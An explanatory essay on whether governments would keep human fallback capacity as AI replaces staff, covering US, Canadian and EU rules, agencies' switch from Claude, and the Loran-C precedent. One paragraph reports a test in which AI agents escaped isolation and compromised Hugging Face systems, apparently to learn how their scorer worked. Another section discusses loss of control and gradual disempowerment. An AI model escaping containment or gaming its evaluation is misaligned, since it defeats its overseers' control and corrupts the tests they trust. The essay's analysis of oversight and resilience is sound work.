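# Would governments keep human fallback capacity once AI outperforms their staff?

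## What is human fallback capacity in a government that runs on AI?

Human fallback capacity is what a government agency would need to perform a function without the AI system that normally performs it: people who know the work, tools they can use, records they can read, and the authority to decide. Governments have begun to give AI work that officials used to do, such as looking for fraudulent medical bills, and policy documents often include a promise that people could take over if the AI failed. To keep that promise, governments would have to fund fallback capacity in every budget, even after years in which the AI has outperformed the staff it replaced. Whether they would keep funding it is an open question, and there are reasons to predict that they would not.

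Human fallback has to run a function acceptably, though not necessarily as well as the AI, and somebody has to decide in advance what counts as acceptable. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the public a defined minimum of service during an AI interruption, enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. A government office could set itself a similar minimum.

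### Three forms in one benefits agency

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits uses an AI to read each claim, check the medical reports and income records, make the decision, and start the payment. The AI decides 4,000 claims a day, while a trained caseworker working from the file can decide eight.

A standby team is a group of staff an agency keeps ready to take over a function that AI normally performs. Matching the AI would take 500 caseworkers. A team with fifty on duty could decide 400 claims a day, a tenth of the usual number, so it would probably start with claimants who have no other income.

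A parallel system is an independent way of doing the same work that the agency keeps running or ready to start. Here it might be older software that applies fixed rules to a claim form to calculate entitlement, using its own servers and its own copy of claimants' records. It could keep existing payments going and settle simple claims, but claims that depend on medical judgement would have to wait for a caseworker.

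A switch-off plan is a written procedure that sets out when staff stop an AI system, who gives the order, and who or what does the work afterwards. In the benefits agency, a named director might have to stop the AI if more than a fixed share of the decisions in a weekly sample were wrong. The plan would also have to cover claims the AI had half finished and the conditions for turning it back on. The Central Digital and Data Office's *UK Public Sector · Reference Operating Model* lists fallback for supplier failure and criteria for reversing a change among the things a reliable service should have in place and have rehearsed.

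The agency would need these forms together. If it had only the switch-off plan, the director could stop the AI, but payments on new claims would stop too. Caseworkers could do little if the only usable copy of the medical evidence were in the AI supplier's system. Perez recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records where an AI cannot alter them, and test whether staff can restore them.

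### Overruling an AI and doing its work

Human oversight means people reviewing or overruling an AI that is still running. It differs from fallback capacity, which is the ability to do the work when the AI stops, but the two are easy to confuse because an official has authority over the machine's decisions in both cases. A reviewer in the benefits agency reads the AI's summary of the file and accepts or rejects its proposed decision. When the AI stops, she no longer gets a summary, so she must find the relevant pages in the medical file, apply the rules, calculate the award and write the reasons herself. She may never have done any of this.

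*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine roles that lawmakers might want a person to play in an automated process. It lists correcting errors separately from resilience, which means acting as a backstop when the system breaks down. One official can fill both roles, but the paper finds that policymakers rarely specify which role they have in mind. According to a commentary in FedScoop, a news site on US government technology, a reviewer may satisfy a human-in-the-loop rule while lacking the information, expertise or time to challenge the system. A reviewer who lacks the expertise to challenge a decision also lacks the expertise to make it without the system.

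Michigan's unemployment agency ran into both problems. Its MiDAS system accused claimants of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not answer, all without an official's involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases that a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap only roughly indicates how much review helped, and the error rate with review was still very high. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. This will help claimants only if the agency employs people who can tell fraud from an honest mistake.

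### What the fallback is for

Five kinds of event could force an agency to fall back on human staff: an outage, a cyberattack, the withdrawal of a supplier, a systematic error, and an AI that pursues aims its operators did not give it. Staff would have to cover for much longer in some of these cases than in others.

An outage usually requires human cover for a few hours or days. BCS, the British professional body for computing, cites the 2025 disruptions at the cloud companies AWS and Cloudflare as signs of how much now depends on single points of failure. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests testing whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week. In the imaginary agency, three days with fifty caseworkers would leave 10,800 claims undecided. The delay would be unpleasant for the claimants, but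 the AI could clear the backlog soon after it was restored.

Seventy-two hours would not have been enough in June 2026. On June 12 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for every customer (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on July 1 that the Commerce Department had permitted their return, and Perez dates the global return of Fable 5 to the same day, nineteen days after the order. By then the imaginary agency would have had more than 68,000 undecided claims.

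Government bodies are also exposed to this kind of loss, sometimes because of their own government's actions. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes such a case at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. At the end of August, two months after that story, FedScoop reported that a federal judge had held the government's measures against Anthropic unlawful, including the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk (*Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The supplier in these disputes still existed and wanted the government as a customer. If a supplier went bankrupt, the agency would have to buy, test and install a replacement, which could easily take months.

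Cyberattacks are harder to classify. An attack that only blocks access to the AI resembles an outage. If attackers corrupt the AI's training data or change the agency's records, staff cannot trust the system again until investigators work out what the attackers affected, which could take weeks or months. The attack may also reach the backup. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables both the main system and its backup, and this risk is the reason for giving the parallel system its own servers.

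After a systematic error, a government needs fallback staff for months, because they must decide new claims while engineers repair the AI and also reopen old ones. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to figures that Crootof and colleagues cite. A team of fifty, each reviewing eight files a day, would need 110 days to review that many cases, with no time left for new claims.

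The remaining event is an AI pursuing aims of its own. In July 2026, during an internal test at the developer OpenAI, about 1,200 of its AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet. According to Perez, 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI took four days to trace the intrusion to its own agents. Its first account described a single system going astray, and fuller reports replaced it five weeks after the disclosure. A company's test with reduced safeguards is quite different from a public service in ordinary operation, but the case gives an idea of how long a diagnosis can take. An agency in the same position would have to do without the AI until it knew what had gone wrong and whether the proposed replacement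 had the same fault, and nobody could predict when that would be.

A standby team also has a different purpose in the long events. Fifty caseworkers can handle the urgent cases for three days while the others wait, but over six months they would leave some 650,000 claims undecided. Their most useful work would then be to train several hundred more caseworkers.

### Why AI safety writers care

The need to keep services running is reason enough for an agency to consider keeping human fallback capacity. Writers on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, also worry about who holds power over a government that no longer needs its staff.

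*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because states, economies and cultures have always needed people to function. Explicit controls such as voting have also helped. A government that relies on people to work, pay taxes and staff its offices has to keep them reasonably healthy and willing. Once machines do the same things better and more cheaply, decision-makers at every level come under pressure to reduce human involvement, and the state loses one of its reasons for looking after its population. The explicit controls weaken too, since those who gain economic power can use it to shape culture and politics. The paper calls this process gradual disempowerment and argues that it could become effectively irreversible even without an AI suddenly seizing power.

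*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues together with a similar one, and objects to their mechanisms. It notes that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. The case for fallback is mostly independent of this dispute, since an agency may become unable to work without its AI whatever happens to humanity at large. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, though, fallback would repair little. A state with a working fallback could return to running its offices with people, but it would not need to, and in their account the state's need for people protected the public.

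Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans*, worry that AI could let a president change what the government does more quickly. They wrote when the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, reportedly hoped to replace federal workers with machines. They point out that a president's order often has little effect until civil servants change what they do, and that the number and continuity of those civil servants make abrupt changes of direction harder. Replacing tens of thousands of officials is a huge undertaking, whereas a single change to an AI's instructions could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group over another. They accept that the same speed might help a newly elected government do what its voters wanted.

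A standby team would restore only part of the restraint that human staff provide, because officials who do not handle claims cannot slow them down. They might still recognise that the rules had changed, and a court or legislature could send the work to them instead of to the AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of how safeguards against AI could fail, makes the most direct link between control and fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical means to stop an AI, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They would judge any delegation to AI by whether it remains reversible in practice. The director of the benefits agency may have every right to switch the AI off, but if a million people would then go unpaid, she will hesitate, perhaps longest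 when the evidence against the AI is serious but incomplete. Sienicki and Sienicki do not regard this outcome as inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested changeover procedures all make stopping easier, provided that the fallback does not depend on the thing that has failed.

### The prediction and three possible outcomes

The prediction that governments would let their fallback go rests on five premises.

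1. Fallback costs money every year. The agency pays for salaries, training, software and record-keeping whether or not the AI fails.
2. Its benefit is unseen. In a quiet year, one in which the AI did not fail badly enough for anyone to use the fallback, the agency has nothing to show for the expense.
3. Better AI lowers the perceived need. The longer the AI performs well, the less likely a serious failure appears.
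4. Unused staff lose skill. This is skill decay, the loss of ability that follows when people stop practising a task.
5. Few people defend it. Those who would benefit are mostly future claimants, who do not know that they will need it.

If all five hold, an agency would probably trim its fallback in one budget round after another until it could no longer do the work. An essay in Social Europe gives much of the reasoning: automation saves money immediately and the saving is easy to report, while the harm from lost capacity comes later and no current decision-maker is accountable for it. The premises can also hold separately. For example, a standby team's skills might decay until it was useless, even if nobody had tried to cut it.

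An agency can do one of three things with its fallback. It may abolish it by disbanding the standby team, retiring the parallel system and withdrawing the switch-off plan, which at least leaves a trace in the budget. It may keep a paper fallback, which exists in plans and organisation charts but could not do the work. American Banker's *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly* describes this suspicion about banks, whose continuity plans list manual reviews and escalation routes even though the banks have cut back the manual routes. Or the agency may keep a working fallback, which its staff could use to run the function to the agreed minimum.

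It is hard to tell from outside whether a fallback works or exists only on paper. The government can find out by waiting for a failure or by holding an AI-off drill, in which staff run the function without its AI and measure the results. The answer may also depend on the event. Fifty caseworkers who have practised for a weekend outage can keep the function running for that weekend, but they may not be able to if the AI supplier goes bankrupt.

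## What must governments keep today, and what do they keep?

The United States, Canada and the European Union all have rules meant to let officials stop a government AI system, but those rules do much less to ensure that people could then do its work. Several American agencies have lost many of the staff who might have done it.

### The American memos

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, has set the American rules in two memos. It issued the first, M-24-10, in March 2024 under President Biden, for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which is now in force. The main duties in M-25-21 apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis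 for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide applications for benefits is high-impact, so the imaginary benefits agency would have to comply. The memo does not cover AI inside national security systems.

The biggest loss for human fallback between the two memos was the opt-out. In 2024, OMB told agencies to give people a convenient way to refuse the AI and have a person handle their case, where practicable. Agencies did not have to offer this choice when they used the AI only to fight fraud, cyberattacks or other crime. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the requirement if the human service would be less fair or if offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency.

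OMB wrote the opt-out to protect citizens, but it would also have kept some caseworkers employed. If two percent of the imaginary agency's claimants had refused the AI, the agency would have needed ten caseworkers to decide their 80 claims a day. They would have worked on real claims with current records, and in a quiet year the agency could have justified their salaries by the claims they had decided. It is hard to know how many people would have used the opt-out, because agencies had to offer it only from December 2024, four months before OMB withdrew it.

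Under M-25-21, people affected by an AI-enabled decision must still have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". In 2024 OMB called this process a "fallback and escalation system", but it helps a person who contests one decision, not an agency that has lost its AI. The officials who hear appeals are still the closest thing to a standby team that M-25-21 provides for, since they know the law and have the authority to decide. But an agency needs only enough of them to handle its appeals, and someone who reviews refusals may have little practice in building a claim from an unsorted medical file.

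OMB also weakened the duty to have a fail-safe, a mechanism that limits the harm when something goes wrong. The 2024 memo required one wherever a person could not step in immediately. M-25-21 requires one only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". In the benefits agency, a fail-safe might freeze payments when the AI's output looked wrong, which would prevent some bad payments but would not get claims decided.

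Both memos also require periodic training for the people who operate an AI, so that they can interpret and act on its output and manage the risks, but neither requires training them to do the work without it.

M-25-21 requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not comply with the minimum practices, and to have a plan for suspending high-impact AI that performs badly. It does not require them to settle who will do the work afterwards. A footnote in OMB's 2024 memo made agencies responsible for working out how to decommission AI they already used without significant disruption to essential government functions, but M-25-21 has no equivalent.

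Neither memo sets money aside for fallback. Before deploying a high-impact AI, an agency must now write an impact assessment that summarises the direct costs and any expected savings, but OMB does not ask for the cost of keeping the old process available. An agency could therefore report the full saving from automation without subtracting the cost of a standby team. In M-25-21, OMB also tells agencies to protect taxpayers from duplicative spending. It mainly wants them to share data, code and models instead of paying for them twice, but a budget examiner could easily call a parallel fallback system duplicative too.

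Other federal policies, which M-25-21 leaves in force, may require agencies to do some continuity planning. An agency that wanted a working fallback could cite those policies to justify it, but OMB's AI rules would not require the agency to pursue one.

### Why dependence makes a waiver easier to justify

An agency can also keep using an AI system that fails to meet a minimum practice if its chief AI officer waives that practice for the system. Under both memos, which use the same wording here, the officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting and find in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

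Suppose the imaginary agency discovers that its AI's impact assessment never got the independent review OMB requires. In the first year, the AI decides a tenth of the claims and 450 caseworkers decide the rest. If the agency stops the AI until a reviewer has finished, each caseworker gets about one extra claim a day. The officer could hardly call that an unacceptable impediment. Five years later, the AI decides every claim and the caseworkers have left. Stopping the AI would then leave 4,000 people a day without a decision, and the officer could truthfully call that unacceptable. She could probably use the other ground too, since claimants without money would come to harm.

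The missing review is just as serious in the fifth year as in the first, but by then the agency is less able to manage without the AI. An agency that has disbanded its standby team therefore has a stronger case for a waiver than one that has kept a good team. I doubt many officials would dismiss caseworkers for this reason, but the rule gives them no reason to keep any.

OMB has put some limits on waivers. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, must certify every year that each waiver remains valid, and must report any new waiver to OMB within 30 days. The agency must usually publish a summary with its justification. These duties would help a journalist or a legislator find agencies that could no longer stop their AI. But OMB does not have to approve a waiver, and M-25-21 also makes the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. The yearly certification will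 not force an agency to give up a waiver either, because each year without caseworkers increases the impediment that justifies it.

### Continuity plans in Canada and a stop button in Europe

Canada comes closer to requiring fallback than OMB, which doesn't make agencies plan for what happens after a system stops. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force in April 2024 requires departments to set up recovery strategies and business continuity plans in case an automated decision system is unavailable. Systems at the lowest of the directive's four impact levels are exempt.

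A department could meet this duty without keeping anyone ready to take over. Its plan might only be to restore the computer system within a day, which would work for an outage but not if the system had been making the wrong decisions. The plan might also name caseworkers who had since retired. The directive leaves the details to the government's general rules on security management, so any duty to rehearse the plan would have to come from those rules.

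Two other Canadian requirements could help. At higher impact levels, a human must make the final decision, which keeps some officials in contact with cases even if the system does most of the analysis. Departments that use proprietary software must also obtain and safeguard every version released. The Treasury Board of Canada ties this requirement to audits and court cases, but a department might also need the copies if its supplier disappeared. The requirement would be harder to apply to a large AI model that runs only on the supplier's servers.

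Canadian departments must train employees to review, explain and oversee the system. At the highest impact level, the courses must recur and the department must be able to verify that staff completed them. But as under OMB's training rules, an employee could pass every course without having decided a case alone.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it while it runs, disregard its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, a supplier may make a system robust through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Backup is therefore optional, and either a second computer or a team of caseworkers would satisfy the provision. A separate article requires bodies that use high-risk AI to assign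 its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it requires these staff only to oversee a running AI.

These duties do not yet apply to European benefits agencies. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety law.

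| Rule | Trained people | Money for fallback | Test without the AI | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (US, 2024, withdrawn) | AI operators; staff for appeals and opt-outs | None | None | Impact assessment |
| M-25-21 (US, 2025) | AI operators; staff for appeals | None | None | Impact assessment; plan to discontinue |
| Canada's directive | Staff trained on the system; human final decisions at higher levels | None | None in the directive itself | Recovery strategy and continuity plan |
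| EU AI Act (not yet applied to high-risk uses) | People able to oversee and halt the AI | None | None | Technical documentation; backup plan optional |

The empty third and fourth columns matter most for whether a fallback works. All these rules provide for testing the AI, and in 2024 OMB wanted agencies to repeat the tests in real-world conditions at least once a year. None of the rules requires a drill with the AI turned off, so an agency could comply for years without anyone discovering that its fallback exists only on paper.

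### The people who might take over

Written rules matter more when agencies lack experienced staff, as some American officials say theirs do. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because cutbacks had left the department without the staff and contract support to do it (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

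Rojas wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and a minimal role. He would let them run without a person only where the agency had a good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a buffer zone between its own systems and the outside. The agency would then monitor the networks and tools continuously. These are sensible ways to limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not provide anyone to do the agent's work if the agency has to turn it off.

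Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. He favoured keeping humans in the loop, and compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, which leaves the giver responsible for the consequences. Will gives no figures for how many people either agency has available, so the exchange is better evidence of how officials think than of how much human capacity remains. Rojas was speaking from experience in IT, and his view may not hold for the parts of the USDA that deal with farmers. Still, he was talking about human oversight, which usually takes fewer people than doing the work, so an agency that cannot staff oversight will struggle to keep a standby team.

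The tax and pensions agencies have lost far more people than a standby team would have. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) went from about 102,000 employees to about 76,000 in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the agency. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that May that better IT and the AI boom would help the IRS keep up its collections. In February 2025 the Social Security Administration announced plans to shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000, and it has since expanded its use of an AI agent to answer calls to its national phone line.

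The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and much of the government's purchasing, has likewise cut its staff and plans to automate a million hours of work, equal to a year's work for about 480 full-time employees at 2,080 paid hours each. Whether this threatens the agency's fallback capacity depends on which work it automates. The agency could lose the ability to fill in standard reports by hand with little harm, but losing the people who can judge a complicated contract would be more serious.

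The Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce in early 2025, and officials then turned to AI to cover some of the work, so the cuts should not be attributed to AI. Rojas likewise gave a lack of resources, not AI's superior performance, as his reason for relying on it. The prediction that fallback will disappear involves a different sequence, in which an agency watches an AI outperform its staff for years and then stops paying for them. The American cuts show that an agency can lose its fallback before it has learned how reliable the AI is, which may be worse, but they do not show that better AI makes officials complacent.

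Abu Dhabi's government digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 has a budget of 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, and aims to automate all government processes and make the emirate the world's first AI-native government by 2027. A department there could still keep people who know how to do the work by hand, but it would need some other reason to do so, because keeping a manual route does not count towards the automation target.

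Most American officials who use AI have not reached that point. A State Department official quoted by Will estimated that StateChat, the department's chatbot, saves people about two hours a week on average, or a twentieth of a forty-hour week. Someone who loses such a tool can still do the job a little more slowly. Agencies at this stage have working fallback without having planned it, because their staff still do most of the work.

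This may not last, as managers are trying to make their staff use AI more. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a defence official who refuses to see any product from their team unless the team has run it through AI at least once. The rule is partly meant to make staff learn, because using AI is "a different skill". Under such a rule, employees will get less practice in working without AI unless another rule requires it.

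### What happened when agencies had to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to phase out the products of Anthropic, whose AI many of them used (Majumdar and Camino Gonzalez, *Trump bans AI firm Anthropic from federal agencies*, 2026). The company had refused to drop its limits on using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The order gave the Defense Department and other agencies six months, but the Departments of State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services all moved to stop using Claude the following Monday (Reuters, *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic*, 2026).

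Officials disclosed where some of the work went, and most of that work went to another company's AI. Health and Human Services directed its employees to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The State Department moved StateChat to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* describes as outdated. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that employees who had built custom tools on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the president's order, to move them to another approved model.

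About 100 Treasury engineers who had been writing software with Anthropic's products switched to coding tools from OpenAI and Google. In FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, a spokesman said the migration had "proceeded easily". The State Department had also prepared in one respect, by building StateChat to work with several models. A source there thought the ban had proved this approach right.

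Other agencies had less idea of what they would do. FedScoop looked at the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had published for 2025 and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The true share was almost certainly higher, because the lists leave out most research and all national security work. NASA used Claude for one chatbot and planned to use it for another, and it was unclear whether either could run on a different model. When ordered to switch off Claude, Health and Human Services immediately disabled its staff's access, and only then told the chief information officers of its divisions to start contingency planning by identifying which other systems depended on Anthropic and what might replace it.

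At the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the federal government, staff stopped using Claude for summaries, drafting and decision support. A spokeswoman said the agency had only begun to introduce the tool and that its functions should not suffer. Losing an AI this early probably does little harm, but this case is not evidence of how the same office would cope after ten years of using one.

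The Pentagon depended on Claude much more heavily, and some of its work did go back to people. According to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one official said that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, which Claude had done before. The official called the change wasteful. So the staff could still do this work without AI, but they regarded it as a step backwards and presumably returned to AI when they could.

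Replacing Claude on classified networks took longer than changing the model behind a chatbot. Saunders, who had helped the military adopt AI chatbots, told the same outlet in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved faster. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other AI suppliers by 10 September, two weeks after the six months had run out. Vincent reports that Michael expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. In October Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude without any operational impact.

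Sankar has an interest in this account. Claude had been part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses to plan strikes, and he told the same interviewer that customers' ability to switch between models was driving his company's commercial growth. But he also indicated why the Pentagon wanted another AI rather than more planners. He said that preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, while one person with AI can do it in four hours (Stan, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, 2026). If those people worked forty-hour weeks, the older method took 4,000 hours of labour, a thousand times as much. No standby team of a plausible size could match that pace, so if the Pentagon lost its AI, it would have to plan fewer strikes or find a replacement.

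The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In September, a month after the district court ruling that FedScoop reported, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate Pentagon designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. The majority treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude a supplier with restrictive terms. It is at least as good a reason to make sure operations can continue without any particular AI.

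Some civilian agencies have kept buying Claude. The Federal Communications Commission signed orders for it in May and July, and the Department of Energy's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The civilian ban is therefore weak evidence of how agencies would manage if a supplier disappeared for good.

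It was also an easier test than many failures would be. The president gave agencies up to six months' notice, rival models were available, and Claude had not corrupted any records or made thousands of wrong decisions that staff had to reopen. The June export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came with no such notice, and when the government relented, it restored Mythos 5 only to selected American organisations, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An agency that had built a service on Mythos 5 would have needed a substitute from the first day, and possibly for much longer than the order lasted.

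The dispute soon convinced Michael that the Pentagon needed contracts with several AI companies. "I need redundancy," he said in March, according to Fortune (2026). In September he called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". A second supplier is a sensible protection against losing the first, and is ready much sooner than a newly trained workforce. The Pentagon therefore came out of its largest AI switch-off with more AI suppliers, while the return to Excel looked to the people involved like a loss of productivity.

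## What happened to earlier backups once the main system outperformed them?

Governments have not used AI long enough to show whether they would keep a fallback through twenty years of good performance, but there are longer records of governments having an older or human method as a backup to another technology that had become plainly better. The closest case is Loran-C, a radio navigation network that the US Coast Guard ran for ships and aircraft. In 2008 the government decided to upgrade Loran as the national backup to the Global Positioning System (GPS). Two years later it began switching Loran off, and as of December 2026 Loran still has no national replacement.

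### Why the government wanted Loran

Loran stations on land send timed radio pulses. A ship's receiver compares the arrival times of pulses from two stations, and the difference places the ship somewhere along a curve on the chart. A second pair of stations gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross. GPS also times radio signals, but from satellites, so it covers the whole world and gives height as well as position. GPS receivers once filled racks but shrank to a chip costing a few dollars. Most navigators had little reason to keep using Loran.

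GPS signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so they are easy to jam. In *Statement of Martin Faga*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Faga (2015) explained that this matters even to people who never navigate, because phone networks, banks and the internet need clocks that agree to about a millionth of a second, and many of them take the time from GPS. Most have local equipment that would keep them running for minutes or hours without GPS. Loran's signals were far stronger and came from the ground, so the same solar storm or jammer was unlikely to disable both systems.

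In 1997 a presidential commission warned of the danger of relying on GPS alone. In 2001 the Department of Transportation's research centre recommended keeping ground-based navigation systems, according to *7 PNT Policy Myths*, a column in the satellite navigation magazine Inside GNSS. In December 2004 President Bush ordered the department to "develop, acquire, operate, and maintain" a backup, as quoted in the *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) by CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency. An independent team then assessed Loran and unanimously advised the government to finish upgrading it and commit to it for twenty years, according to *eLoran, dead on arrival?*, a post on the boating electronics site Panbo.

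eLoran, the upgraded version of Loran, would fix a position to within about ten metres and supply time accurate enough for phone networks. On 4 February 2008 the White House sent Congress a budget that moved Loran, with $34.5 million and 294 positions, into a Homeland Security office responsible for emergency communications (Inside GNSS's *President’s 2009 Budget Proposal Directs DHS to Implement eLORAN*). Three days later DHS (2008) announced that it would begin implementing eLoran as the national backup. By then Loran also had a presidential order and a technical recommendation behind it.

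### How it lost its funding

A year later the department removed the money. Its spokesman called Loran-C antiquated and said only a small segment of the population used it (Nextgov's *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS* (2009)). In May 2009 President Obama declared the system obsolete. His administration listed it in *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings*, a volume of proposed budget cuts, and claimed closing it would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The White House said the volume's 121 proposals were worth nearly $17 billion in the first year, so Loran-C accounted for about 0.2 percent of that total.

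The administration argued that several departments already had backups for their own critical uses, that Loran-C in its current state could not serve as a national backup for GPS, and that the government could still develop a national system later. It did not argue that GPS needed no backup. These arguments all had some merit, and the old network did need an upgrade before it could do the job. But Homeland Security had chosen that upgrade in 2008, and closing the stations removed the sites, equipment and staff it would have started with.

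Dana Goward, a retired Coast Guard captain who runs the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, which campaigns for a GPS backup, blames mid-level officials at OMB. In the group's *Great Questions!*, he recalls that they removed Loran's funding during the change of administration, over the objections of nearly every government engineer involved. He also mentions talk within the government that keeping Loran would show a lack of faith in GPS and endanger GPS funding. Goward is an advocate and reports the motive as hearsay, though OMB's director did promote the list of cuts in a blog post. If he is right about the motive, officials who had just bought an expensive AI could be similarly embarrassed to ask for a standby team.

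In October 2009, Congress allowed Loran to be terminated only after two certifications. The head of the Coast Guard had to certify that closing Loran would not harm maritime safety, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to certify that the country did not need Loran's infrastructure as a backup to GPS. Both officials did so. The requirement was a weaker safeguard than it looked, because Congress had given the second judgement to a department that had already dropped Loran from its budget.

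The U.S. Coast Guard announced in *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) that 24 American stations would begin going off the air on 8 February and that all would be silent by 1 October. It added that Loran-C had never been established or intended as a backup for the whole of GPS. That was true of the original 1957 system, but Homeland Security had announced that role for its successor in 2008. The Coast Guard acknowledged that the department was still examining whether critical infrastructure needed a single national backup for precise time, but considered it unnecessary to keep Loran running in the meantime.

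On 15 October 2010, two weeks after the last Loran-C station was due to stop transmitting, the president signed a law requiring Homeland Security to complete a study of whether the country needed a backup navigation system. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, the government's legislative history, records this sequence.

Loran had defenders throughout. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) records that the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association warned against closing it before another backup existed. A senator, a boat owners' association and an industry standards body also objected. The prediction about AI rests on the assumption that few people will defend a fallback, but Loran's history suggests that a fallback can be shut down even when organised groups defend it.

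### Sixteen years of trying to replace it

Congress began to reconsider within five years. In December 2014 it forbade the department to dismantle the remaining stations for the time being, though people had already vandalised some of them or stripped them for scrap metal. Faga told the subcommittee the next summer that a basic timing service using the old sites would cost about $40 million and could start in less than a year. That was little more than the government had expected to save in the first year without Loran. A full upgraded system for the continental United States would have cost several hundred million dollars to build and run for twenty years. The old network cost about $36 million a year, or some $720 million over twenty years, so the upgraded system might not have cost more. Faga sat on a federal advisory board that had repeatedly recommended eLoran, so his figures may be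 optimistic.

By then the infrastructure also had no obvious owner. At least seven agencies or departments held parts of it, and Faga thought it most urgent to put one of them in charge.

In December 2018 Congress passed the National Timing Resilience and Security Act, which told the Secretary of Transportation to provide for a land-based timing system to back up GPS, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". RNTF's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026) states that no administration has asked for money to carry out the act, and that all the money Congress did provide has gone to studies and trials. RNTF also understands that every president's budget since 2018 has asked Congress to repeal the act. The Biden administration did propose repeal in 2021, while requesting $10 million for further research into GPS backups (GPS World's *$17M proposed for DOT resilient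 PNT initiatives*).

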